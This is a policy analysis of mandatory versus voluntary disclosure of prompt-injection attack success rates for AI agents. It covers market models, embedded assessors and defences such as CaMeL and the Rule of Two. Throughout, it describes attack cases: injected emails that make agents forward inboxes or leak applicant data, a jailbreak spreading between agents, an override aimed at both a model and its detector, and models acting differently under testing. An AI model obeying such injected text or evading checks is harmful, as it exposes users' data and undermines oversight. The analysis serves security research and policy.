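If every maker had to publish an accurate and comparable attack success rate, buyers would pay up to 16 for a secure agent and no more than 6 for an insecure one. The maker of the secure agent could stay in business, and the maker of the insecure one would have a reason to improve it.

Even an imperfect rate can keep the secure maker in the market. Suppose that every secure agent gets a good rate, but so does a third of the insecure ones, because the test misses their weaknesses. If half of all agents are secure, then three-quarters of those with a good rate are secure. An agent with a good rate is therefore worth 0.75 × 16 + 0.25 × 6 = 13.5 to a buyer, which is enough for the secure maker to stay. The table repeats the calculation for other starting points.

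| Share of agents that are secure | Most that buyers pay without rates | Most that buyers pay for an agent with a good rate | Can secure makers cover their cost of 12? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 13.0 | 14.8 | Yes, with or without rates |
| 50% | 11.0 | 13.5 | Only with rates |
| 40% | 10.0 | 12.7 | Only with rates |
| 10% | 7.0 | 8.5 | No |

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in an experiment with 330 people. Participants judged skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems, of which three, six or nine were low-quality "lemons". Some participants saw no information about the systems. Others saw an accuracy score, on which a third of the lemons looked as good as the best systems.

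Participants earned 30 coins for each correct answer. When three in ten systems were lemons, seeing the score raised participants' earnings by about 36 coins per task, or roughly one more correct answer in ten. With six lemons, the gain was about 24 coins. With nine, it was 8 coins and not statistically significant. The scores helped people avoid bad systems but did not make them delegate more often.

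The experiment is good evidence that ordinary people can use an incomplete quality measure, but weaker evidence for a law on attack success rates, because the scores measured accuracy rather than security and the prices were fixed. The sellers were also simulated, so it couldn't test whether disclosure makes companies invest more.

Erlei and colleagues point out that, in practice, sellers disclose selectively, delay bad news or make it hard to understand. This weakens the argument that no law is needed because secure developers could publish their rates voluntarily and buyers could assume the worst about the rest. Publishing a rate can also make a developer look bad. VentureBeat remarked that Anthropic's 31.5% browser rate "looks like a liability", although rivals had published nothing comparable. Requiring all developers to publish their rates would reduce that disadvantage.

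The lemons model doesn't describe the whole market. Anthropic told CAISI that large enterprises already demand security guarantees before they use agents for sensitive work, and that companies are responding. These buyers can also run their own tests. Anthropic and OpenAI train their models to resist injection without any duty to publish, which a strict lemons model would not predict. Their progress has been uneven, with VentureBeat reporting that OpenAI's robustness score for attacks through connectors fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5, and that Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 in coding. The lemons argument probably applies best to consumers and small businesses, which can't test agents or negotiate over them.

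### People who never chose the agent

An insecure agent can harm people who had no part in buying it. Hayum and colleagues give the example of an attacker who directs a hospital's agent to steal patients' records. The patients can't choose a different agent.

Informing the buyer doesn't solve this problem. Suppose each insecure agent in the earlier example also does 3 worth of damage to outsiders. The agent is worth 6 to its buyer and costs 5 to supply, so each sale causes a net loss of 2 once that damage is counted. A fully informed buyer would still pay 5.5 for it. A public rate doesn't prevent the sale, but it lets other people react. An insurer could raise a hospital's premium, or a business partner could refuse to let the agent into a shared system. Neither could do so if the developer showed its rate only to customers under a confidentiality agreement.

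Agents can also pass attacks to each other. Hayum and colleagues cite an experiment in which Gu and colleagues placed a jailbreak in the memory of one agent in a network of a million. After 27 to 31 rounds of random one-to-one interactions, the jailbreak had spread to every agent. Hayum and colleagues acknowledge that real networks are less uniform, but anyone whose agent interacts with other people's agents has some interest in how secure those agents are.

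### A record for researchers and a baseline for regulators

Researchers need results they can follow for years. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper and colleagues, 2025), the predecessor of the index by Staufer and colleagues, covered 67 systems and found "scant public information" about safety policies and evaluations. A year later the gap remained, although the two indexes used different selection criteria, so their totals don't show a trend. When developers publish rates, they often change the test. A reporting requirement could make them run the old test alongside the new one for at least one release, so researchers could connect the two series.

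A regulator needs to know how current products perform before it sets a maximum attack success rate. Otherwise it might choose one that every agent already meets or that none can reach. Officials would face this problem in writing the minimum security requirements that Mallah wants for agents the federal government buys. Baseline rates could also reveal shared weaknesses, since nearly all the agents in the 2025 index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. But a regulator could get the same information from confidential reports, so its needs are a stronger argument for requiring developers to report their rates to it than for requiring them to publish.

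### What a duty would cover

The various proposals agree fairly well on what developers should test, and leave more open about when they should do it.

Staufer and colleagues object that few published evaluations test the whole agent, including its tools and memory. Mallah wants tests to reproduce the full production environment. Anthropic agrees that security depends on the whole system, but says tests of a model are much easier for outsiders to standardize than tests of a particular product's protections. A rule could deal with this by requiring the model's developer to publish a rate without safeguards and the company selling the agent to publish one for the finished product. Customers who build on the bare model would use the first figure.

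VentureBeat tells buyers to treat any surface without a published rate as untested. Mallah wants developers to test injection through each data source the agent reads. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* recommends repeating attack attempts and giving results for each harmful task as well as the average, since some tasks do far more damage than others.

At minimum, developers would test an agent at release. The measured rate can become outdated even if the product stays the same, because attackers improve their methods. It can also become outdated if a company changes the agent's tools or permissions without changing its model. Testing every year and after any major change would address both problems, but it would cost more.

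Mallah argues that people with no commercial interest in an agent should assess its risks, and that they must check whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Hayum and colleagues want developers to use adaptive attackers. They cite work by Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against 12 defences for which near-zero rates had originally been reported. If a law required companies to publish a rate but let them choose the attacker, they could comply by choosing a weak one and reporting a rate near zero. Some of the checking could be done by government testers such as CAISI, which has already evaluated several Claude models before release under a voluntary agreement.

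Standardizing all this is difficult. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) describes agent security as a young field in which agents are still hard to evaluate. The forum sees this as a reason for careful guidance. A legislator could equally see it as a reason to let CAISI write and update the test, rather than put the details in a statute.

### The burden on small developers

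Testing costs don't shrink in proportion to a company's size. If a proper test cost $200,000, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.04% of it on the test, while one with $2 million would spend 10%. The cost could drive small companies out and leave buyers with fewer agents to choose from. Anthropic says realistic tests currently take "a bespoke engineering effort every time", which suggests the problem is real.

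Supporters usually answer concerns about the burden of reporting by proposing a threshold. California and New York already limit their main AI safety duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Mallah would require only "lightweight" incident reports, and only above a certain level of capability or deployment. Security assessments would also vary with what an agent can do, so a research assistant that only reads internal files would need far less testing than an agent that can make payments.

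Such a threshold would still cover many of the companies that publish little. In the 2025 index, agents for business workflows had no public information for 69 of 104 safety fields, and that category includes products from Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce.

Shared tools could lower the cost of testing for other developers. CAISI has open-sourced its improvements to AgentDojo, including new tests for data theft and automated phishing. Anthropic wants more investment in test environments that developers can reuse.

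Revenue is a poor guide to risk, though. OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, became widely popular within weeks in early 2026, and Hayum and colleagues describe the agents running on it as often insecure. A revenue threshold could miss a project like that. Staufer and colleagues used other measures to choose agents for their index, including 10,000 online searches or, for open-source projects, 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. A law could use similar measures, but a volunteer project might have nobody to pay for the test.

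Exempting small developers also brings back the lemons problem among them. Buyers can't tell whether a small developer that publishes no rate is hiding a bad result or never ran the test. They will offer the same low price to both, and the secure small developer suffers most. Subsidizing the official test for exempt companies would let that developer prove its security without forcing the others to pay for testing.

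## The case for voluntary or confidential reporting

Some opponents of a public mandate would let each developer decide what to publish, because they expect a legal requirement to lead to worse tests. Others agree that outsiders should see the results, but would send the full set only to governments, independent assessors and large customers, and give the public a summary.

### Leaving publication to developers

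Prompt injection benchmarks quickly stop being useful, as Anthropic found with ART. Laws move more slowly, and Illinois's AI law, signed in July 2026, requires no audits until 2028. If a law had required developers to report ART results, they would still be publishing them even though the results no longer distinguish one release from the next.

Requiring a particular test would also give developers good reason to train their models on similar attacks, and the published rate could then fall while unfamiliar attacks kept working. It also isn't clear which test a law should require. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in June 2026 that many agent security issues still lack standardised benchmarks or adversarial testing methods.

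Headlines can also quote one published rate and omit another. A reader who saw Anthropic's 31.5% browser rate for Claude Opus 4.8, but not the 0.08% in auto mode, could easily conclude that Anthropic sells the riskiest agent.

A legal duty to report might even make developers less willing to look for weaknesses. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, raised this possibility in a preliminary note on what companies should disclose, according to a summary on the news aggregator PulseAugur. Engineers want a test in which attacks succeed fairly often, since each success gives them something to fix, but whoever has to defend the number in public wants one in which attacks rarely succeed. A company that had to publish the result might therefore choose a less demanding test.

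These objections count most against a law that requires one specific benchmark. A law that required developers to publish whatever they measured, along with the test conditions, wouldn't force them to keep using a bad test. They could still choose a weak attacker, but they can also do that when publication is voluntary.

### The unravelling argument

Economists have a more ambitious argument for voluntary reporting, that nearly all developers will end up publishing anyway. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), independently argued that every seller except the worst will disclose if buyers can verify what sellers tell them and treat silence as bad news.

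Suppose five developers sell agents that differ only in security. Buyers who knew how secure each agent was would pay 16, 14, 12, 10 and 8 for them. If nobody publishes anything, buyers pay the average, 12. The developer of the most secure agent can get 16 by publishing, so it does. Buyers now know that the other four agents are worth 11 on average, so the next developer publishes to get 14, and so on. In the end, only the developer of the least secure agent hasn't published, and buyers can work out that its agent is worth 8.

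The last column of the table shows what happens if publishing costs each developer the equivalent of 2.5 per sale.

| Value of the agents still silent | What buyers pay for a silent agent | What the best of them earns by publishing, if publishing is free | What it earns if publishing costs 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 14, 12, 10, 8 | 12 | 16 | 13.5 |
| 14, 12, 10, 8 | 11 | 14 | 11.5 |
| 12, 10, 8 | 10 | 12 | 9.5 |
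| 10, 8 | 9 | 10 | 7.5 |

With the cost of publishing included, the process stops at the third row, because the developer of the agent worth 12 would earn 9.5 by publishing and 10 by staying silent. Three of the five developers publish nothing, and the worst agent sells for 10 although it is worth 8.

Publicly reporting attack success rates for AI agents requires proper testing, which burdens small developers most. Any developer also risks negative coverage if the rate looks bad.

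The argument also assumes that buyers know the seller has something to disclose. Ronald Dye dropped this assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) and found that sellers with bad news can then hide among those with no news. Suppose that 50 agents are worth 16 and 50 are worth 6, and that developers have tested half of each group. The developers of the 25 agents with good results publish them. Of the remaining 75 agents, 25 are worth 16 and 50 are worth 6, so buyers who can't tell them apart will pay about 9.3. A developer that knows its agent is worth 6 therefore does better by staying silent. This probably matters little for the largest AI developers, since everyone knows they test for prompt injection, but it matters a great deal for a company that has built an agent on someone else's model and may never have tested it.

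Verification is a problem even when developers are truthful, because a developer can accurately report a rate of zero against a weak attacker. Buyers in Milgrom's model would assume the worst about every detail the developer left out, such as the number of attempts. Real buyers have to know which details to look for and agree on what counts as better, which is hard when a ranking can reverse with the number of attempts.

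People also tend to be too generous when someone withholds information. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin ran a laboratory game in which one player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. The other player had to guess the number. Guessers overestimated the numbers of silent players, so players with low numbers often gained by staying silent. A corporate security team that follows VentureBeat's advice and treats every unreported surface as untested will avoid this mistake, but most people installing a browser agent won't know that the developer could have reported an attack success rate.

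Voluntary disclosure seems to have started spreading and then stalled. OpenAI published much more about prompt injection in its system cards during 2026. Competition may be part of the reason, though nobody has shown this. But Google did not follow with Gemini 3, and most companies that sell agents still publish no safety results. Market pressure seems able to get a few large developers that sell to expert buyers to disclose more, but there is little sign that it affects companies further down the supply chain.

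Some of the failures can be fixed without requiring developers to publish attack success rates. If developers had to say whether they had tested an agent for prompt injection, but not what they found, those with bad results could no longer be mistaken for developers that had never tested.

### How confidential reporting works elsewhere

Other industries have long experience of giving security and safety information to some people and withholding it from the rest.

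When a company buys a penetration test, outside specialists try to break into its systems and report each flaw, its severity and the steps to reproduce it. The company fixes what it can and often pays the testers to check the fixes. Large customers then ask for the report before they sign a contract, and the company shares it, or a shortened version, under a confidentiality agreement. Accountants who audit a company's security controls also write separate reports for customers and the public. The SOC 2 report, which goes to customers, describes the auditor's tests and results, while the shorter SOC 3 report is for anyone. For an AI agent, a confidential report could give a bank the attack success rate for each tool the agent would have, under the permissions the bank plans to use, which would be more useful to the bank than any rate on a system card.

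Sector information-sharing centres deal with attacks rather than product quality. In 1998 the US government encouraged industries to set them up, and banks had one by 1999. A member that sees a new attack reports it to the centre, which can remove the member's name and warn the others. A colour label sets who may see a warning: red for the named recipients only, amber for their organisations and clients, green for the wider community and clear for everyone. A centre like this would suit prompt injection well, because text that hijacks one company's email agent may also work on another company's agent built on the same model. The organisers of the Gray Swan competition similarly shared their successful attacks selectively. But members use these centres to defend themselves, and a buyer can't tell from a list of recent attacks which agent to choose.

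Aviation's confidential reporting system grew out of a 1974 crash. That December, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. Since 1976, NASA has run a reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator. Pilots, controllers and others send NASA accounts of mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes the names and other identifying details. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

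NASA puts many of the reports in a public database without naming who made the mistake. Under the same rule for AI agents, the public would learn how hijackings happen but not whose product was involved, which a customer comparing two agents needs to know.

### Letting assessors inside

AI developers have recently begun a version of confidential reporting in which outside specialists, called embedded assessors or evaluators, work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) explains why. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable, but says some safety information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and conclusions.

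Anthropic has given six METR employees what it calls employee-like access, with workspace and equipment. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

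OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe narrower terms than METR's at Anthropic. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further details from Apollo.

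| Assessor and company | Who has access, and to what | What the assessor may publish | What the company may redact |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access, including internal tools | Its risk assessments, with no company veto | Certain sensitive findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with access to selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports. It may use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
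| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks, with access to a handful of models and selected alignment tests | One report, covering released models only | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

All three can tell readers when redactions affect their conclusions. Transluce will also give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and will publish a list of the access it requested and the access OpenAI refused. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is working more like a consultant. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them.

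Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of OpenAI's assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

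Reviewers who are free to publish their conclusions may still be unable to publish the evidence for them. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reported that Anthropic could have vetoed their review for METR or redacted any part of it, but had redacted nothing. The following month, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The most likely explanation is that deeper access gives a company more to redact, since the October reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal Risk Report, while the November team had seen far more that a competitor would want.

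OpenAI's first assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, and METR's November report on Anthropic covered how much AI speeds up the company's research. None of OpenAI's assessors is measuring how often strangers can hijack its products. Both companies could add prompt injection later. Having time to fix a weakness before publication would matter more for prompt injection than for these topics. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists such time among the seven principles OpenAI wants assessors to follow.

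### What the industry's own brief recommends

The Frontier Model Forum would be a natural place to agree on sharing test results, since its members are the large developers. In March 2025 it announced that they had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. But in its June 3, 2026, brief on agent security, the Forum did not recommend sharing attack success rates or other test results with the public, with governments or among members.

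The Frontier Model Forum's brief treats security as a responsibility shared by developers, companies that deploy agents, toolmakers and users. The Forum says developers should assess the general risks of likely uses of their models and work with the other parties on safeguards. Deployers should monitor their agents and, where appropriate, keep logs for investigating incidents. The Forum also wants users to understand the risks of particular uses, and says a failure does more damage when the user has granted the agent more permissions. It acknowledges trade-offs involving "meaningful transparency" but doesn't explain them. The brief gives a user deciding whether to let an agent read and answer email sensible advice, such as limiting whom the agent can write to, but no way to tell which agents resist attacks better.

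### What ordinary users would learn

Under confidential reporting, a person who installs a browser agent at home would not see the full reports, but supporters can reply that other people's scrutiny protects that person too. If a bank reads a penetration test and makes the developer fix the model, everyone who uses the model benefits. The argument is weaker when the bank relies instead on its own settings or on a safeguard that home users can leave off.

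Airline passengers don't need to compare safety records because the FAA must certify an aircraft type before airlines can carry passengers in it, and can ground the fleet later. No American agency has to approve an email agent before it goes on sale. Confidential reports to a government that can't act on them would leave users relying on the developer's goodwill.

Outsiders therefore rely heavily on the public summary, and its quality depends on how much evidence the assessor can include. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows that a good summary is possible. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR could state that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, it had left out nothing important to its conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this should be the normal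 aim. Outsiders who see only a verdict can't tell a demanding assessor from a friendly one, so a company can hire the friendly one. Cotra adds that private sharing between AI companies "has been tried" with great difficulty, so rivals learn about each other's methods mainly from what they publish. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, but a buyer told only that an agent's security is "adequate" would also be unable to tell how demanding the assessor was.

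A summary could include findings on specific safety claims as well as a verdict. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors check such claims by developers and publicly report their findings, much as auditors do in other high-stakes industries. A developer might claim that an attacker with 100 attempts has less than a 5% chance of hijacking its browser agent on the default settings. The assessor could confirm or reject the claim without publishing any attacks.

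Such a claim contains a rate, and Anthropic's reasons for confidentiality don't obviously extend to it. A percentage reveals nothing about computing power or training methods, though whether it helps attackers is a separate dispute. Keeping the full results private is much easier to justify, because they include the text of every successful attack and the details of the defences. Transluce, which has accepted OpenAI's restrictions on its work there, says embedded assessments of this kind "cannot supplant other forms of public transparency, accountability, and oversight".

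## The case for publishing something other than a rate

Some security researchers think an attack success rate is the wrong thing to disclose, whether publicly or in a confidential report. The rate is an average over attacks that a tester chose, while a real attacker looks for one that works and keeps using it. They think developers should instead describe how they built the agent: what it can read, what it can do, and what it can't do even when an attack has fooled the model.

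### Why 99% is a failing grade

The best-known version of the argument comes from Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection. In *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI* (2022), he wrote that a defence that works 99% of the time is no good, because attackers will find the 1% gap.

Ordinary reliability differs from security because its failures happen by chance. The Economist suggested that AI engineers should work like Victorian builders, who used more iron than they needed because they couldn't trust its quality. Willison (2025), in *How to stop AI’s “lethal trifecta”*, replied that this is good advice for most software built on language models but not for security. Extra iron protects a bridge because heavy loads reach its weakest girder only by chance, while attackers look for the weakest point in a system.

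Suppose a tester has 100 malicious emails, and an agent falls for one of them every time it reads it. The attack success rate is 1%. If these emails reached users at random, one in a hundred would do harm, and a company could budget for that as it does for broken hard drives. But an attacker who tries the emails in turn will find the one that works after about 50 attempts on average. The attacker can then send it to everyone who uses the agent, so every attack those users face succeeds even though the agent hasn't changed.

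A second safeguard helps less against deliberate attacks than against chance failures. If 1% of attacks succeed against the model and a filter misses 1%, and the two fail independently, only one random attack in 10,000 gets through. But an attacker can write a single text that targets both. Willison's 2022 article includes an early example by Marco Bueno, which tells the model to ignore its instructions and then tells the injection detector to report that nothing happened.

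Recent tests show that attack success rates depend heavily on which attacks are used. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), none of a selection of older test cases worked against a recent model, but 17.5% of newly generated ones did. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that none of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, but they warned against taking this for general robustness, since stronger adaptive attacks might work.

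Reporting how often attackers succeed at least once in many attempts partly answers the objection, because it accounts for an attacker who keeps searching. But the rate still reflects the attacker used in the test, and a real one may be more skilled or more patient.

Willison wants the kind of protection that programmers have against SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into an input such as a web form. Programmers stop it by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Willison (2025) argues that this works every time when applied correctly and that fixing a mistake restores full protection. Training a model to resist injections does not guarantee either result.

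### What developers would disclose instead

The table shows what such a disclosure might look like for an imaginary email assistant.

| What the developer discloses | Example |
|---|---|
| What the agent can read | All incoming mail, including mail from strangers, and the user's calendar |
| What it can do on its own | Label messages and draft replies |
| What needs the user's approval | Deleting anything, or writing to a new address |
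| What holds whatever the model does | The mail server rejects messages to new addresses unless the user has approved them |
| Known flaws and fixes | A calendar invitation could add an address to the approved list; fixed in version 2.3 |

Outsiders can check some of this, but it takes work. For *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) built test websites to find out what the agents in seven browsers could read and do. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's content, even when one page is embedded in the other. Four of the agents could read across that boundary: ChatGPT Atlas in its agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. If an injection succeeds, a malicious page could use such an agent to steal what the user sees on another site. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated this on Atlas. Firefox's agent received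 only the main text of a page, and only after the user clicked a button.

They often couldn't tell whether an agent was unable to do something or its model had refused. The difference matters because a better injection might get the model to comply but can't give the agent an ability it lacks. The developer could say in a sentence which it was.

Descriptions of a design can be vague or wrong too. Google has said that Chrome's agent can reach only websites related to the user's task, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner couldn't establish how it decides which ones are related. When OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, Willison's main complaint was that the company had given too little detail about its protections. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, then described several, including a "watch mode" that pauses the agent on sensitive sites if the user looks at another tab. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI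 CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) reports that he tried it on GitHub and a banking site, and the agent kept working after he switched to another application. A user can test a claim like that in a few minutes, which isn't true of an attack success rate.

The list of known flaws would resemble the CVE records for ordinary software. A 2026 forum post about AI agents that maintain code on GitHub argues that researchers should analyse whole attacks on real systems instead of compiling statistics. For such an attack to work, a stranger must be able to start the agent, the stranger's text must reach the model, the model must obey it, and the agent must hold credentials that can do damage. According to the post, most reported attacks on these agents fail to meet at least one of these conditions. Simulations can also miss attacks that do work. In one real case,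 the agent had to look beyond the obvious place to find an access token, and a firewall then stopped it from sending the token to another website. The attack succeeded only when the agent posted the token as a comment on the project.

The reports proposed in the post would give the software versions, the agent's permissions, the exact text of the attack and the failed attempts. Such a report is excellent evidence about one configuration and often helps identify the fix, but a buyer can't use it to judge whether a rival's agent is safer.

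### Meta's Rule of Two

A developer can limit the damage from prompt injection by restricting what the agent is allowed to combine. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties:

- The agent processes material from untrusted sources.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent should have at most two of these in one session. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent.

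Meta's example is an email assistant that reads a spam message telling it to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. The attack needs all three properties, so the developer can stop it by removing any one of them. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to the real inbox, or ask the user before writing to anyone new. Each option makes the assistant less useful or more annoying. Meta also says the rule doesn't cover lesser harms, such as false statements in the agent's answer, and can fail if users approve requests without reading them.

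### How CaMeL contains an attack

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, lets an agent have all three properties but controls how information moves between them. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a meeting reminder.

1. A "privileged" language model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program: fetch the email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder.
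2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program. It fetches the email without showing it to the privileged model.
3. A second, "quarantined" model reads the email and returns an address. This model has no tools, so it can't send or delete anything.
4. The interpreter tags the address with its source. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain, the tags also record who may read each piece of data.
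5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. If the policy allows only trusted recipients and this address isn't one, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user.

If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, the privileged model never sees it, and the program has no step that forwards anything. A subtler attack would trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this, which was a flaw in an earlier design by Willison. CaMeL builds on that design, and its tags and policy are meant to catch the substituted address.

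CaMeL therefore guarantees that injected text can't add an action to the program, however persuasive the text is. How well it protects data depends on its policies, which somebody has to write and maintain. The policies also apply to each action separately. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that such policies can't naturally express a rule about the whole task, such as one requiring the agent to resolve or escalate a security incident before it finishes.

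Neither CaMeL nor the Rule of Two would fully stop the Gray Swan competition attack that made an email assistant hide a message about a deadline. Both could keep the assistant from marking the message as read without approval, but a fooled model could still leave the message out of its summary.

### What the guarantee costs

CaMeL's privileged model has to plan without seeing the material it is working on, which makes many tasks harder. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested CaMeL on 15 open-weight models, most of them small. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, but the agents completed 24.9% of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.4% without a defence, and processed more than three times as much text. One model failed to produce a working program in 68% of runs.

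CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. When Peters-Gill and colleagues applied it to teams of cooperating agents, the share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran CaMeL without security policies, which would probably reduce completion further by blocking some actions and requiring approval for others.

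CaMeL is also slow. *AttriGuard* (2026) measured an average of 165 seconds per task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, one to two orders of magnitude longer than an undefended agent takes. A developer can get most of the protection while giving up much less. In *DefenseComposer* (2026), CaMeL completed 30.0% of ordinary tasks, while a lighter combination of defences completed 77.5% and let 0.4% of attacks succeed. Many companies would choose the lighter combination. Willison objects that attackers will look for the 0.4% of attacks that succeed.

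Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect this way, because the plan is made before the screen's contents are known. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planner write a program with a branch for each situation it predicted. The resulting agent retained up to 57% of a frontier model's performance when a task counted as done if any of five attempts succeeded. With a single attempt, it retained 28%.

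The newest browser design, described in *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), does better. It hides text written by strangers from the model that controls the browser, and requires approval when such text could influence a consequential action. Agents using it completed 67.1% to 86.1% of ordinary tasks, depending on the model, and asked for approval 1.84 times per completed task. The design requires website operators to label which parts of their pages strangers can write, and the researchers assumed in their tests that the user never approves a harmful request.

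Zverev and colleagues also calculated an attack success rate in a way that addresses much of Willison's objection. Whenever a model had read an attacker's text, they let the attacker dictate the model's response, as if every injection worked. No attack succeeded against SPIDES, while 53.2% to 73.2% succeeded against a rival design that only restricts data moving between websites. Better-worded injections wouldn't raise these rates.

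### Why rates may still be needed

Designs also fail, sometimes in ways their makers didn't foresee. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The first agent fetched the data safely, but the second put the summary into its instructions to the third, which treated everything in them as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. A developer could truthfully have published that CaMeL protected every agent in the system. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the flaw by passing instructions and data between agents separately.

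Foerster and colleagues got past their own design with an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice. The program already contained a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. CaMeL's guarantee technically held, because the attacker hadn't added an action to the program.

A bigger practical problem is that few agents on sale have a security guarantee to disclose. Zverev and colleagues say that most defences in use are probabilistic, so they make a successful attack less likely without ruling it out. The probes and the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode work this way. If two such agents have the same permissions and ask for approval at the same points, descriptions of their design won't help a buyer choose between them, but attack success rates might.

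A lower rate can also force attackers to make more attempts. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, accepts that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but says developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. On the benchmark he cites, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same chance of success, an attacker would need about 500 attempts on average against Opus 5 and 32 against GPT-5.6 Sol.

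Some attackers will give up before they succeed. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) describes a public challenge in which people sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, trying to make it reveal a secret. None succeeded, which surprised Willison. The assistant's main protection seems to have been a short list of written rules. But in Anthropic's computer-use test, an automated attacker with 200 attempts per scenario succeeded against the same model in most scenarios, so the challenge's result may depend heavily on the setting and the attackers.

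Willison conceded in 2022 that a defence that works 95% of the time may be enough for some applications. It is least likely to be enough where attackers can easily make many attempts and nobody notices the failed ones. Sending 500 emails takes little effort, but a company that monitors all its users for new kinds of attack, as Willison points out OpenAI can, has 500 chances to spot the attack. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, the attacker can practise on a private copy and send only the email that works.

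## Does a published rate help attackers?

Attackers can read system cards too. If 3.1% of injections work on one product and 0.2% work on its rival, an attacker can use the comparison as easily as a customer can. How much the attacker gains depends on how much anyone could learn by testing the two products, and on how much work an attack would still take once the rates were known.

### What an attacker learns from a rate

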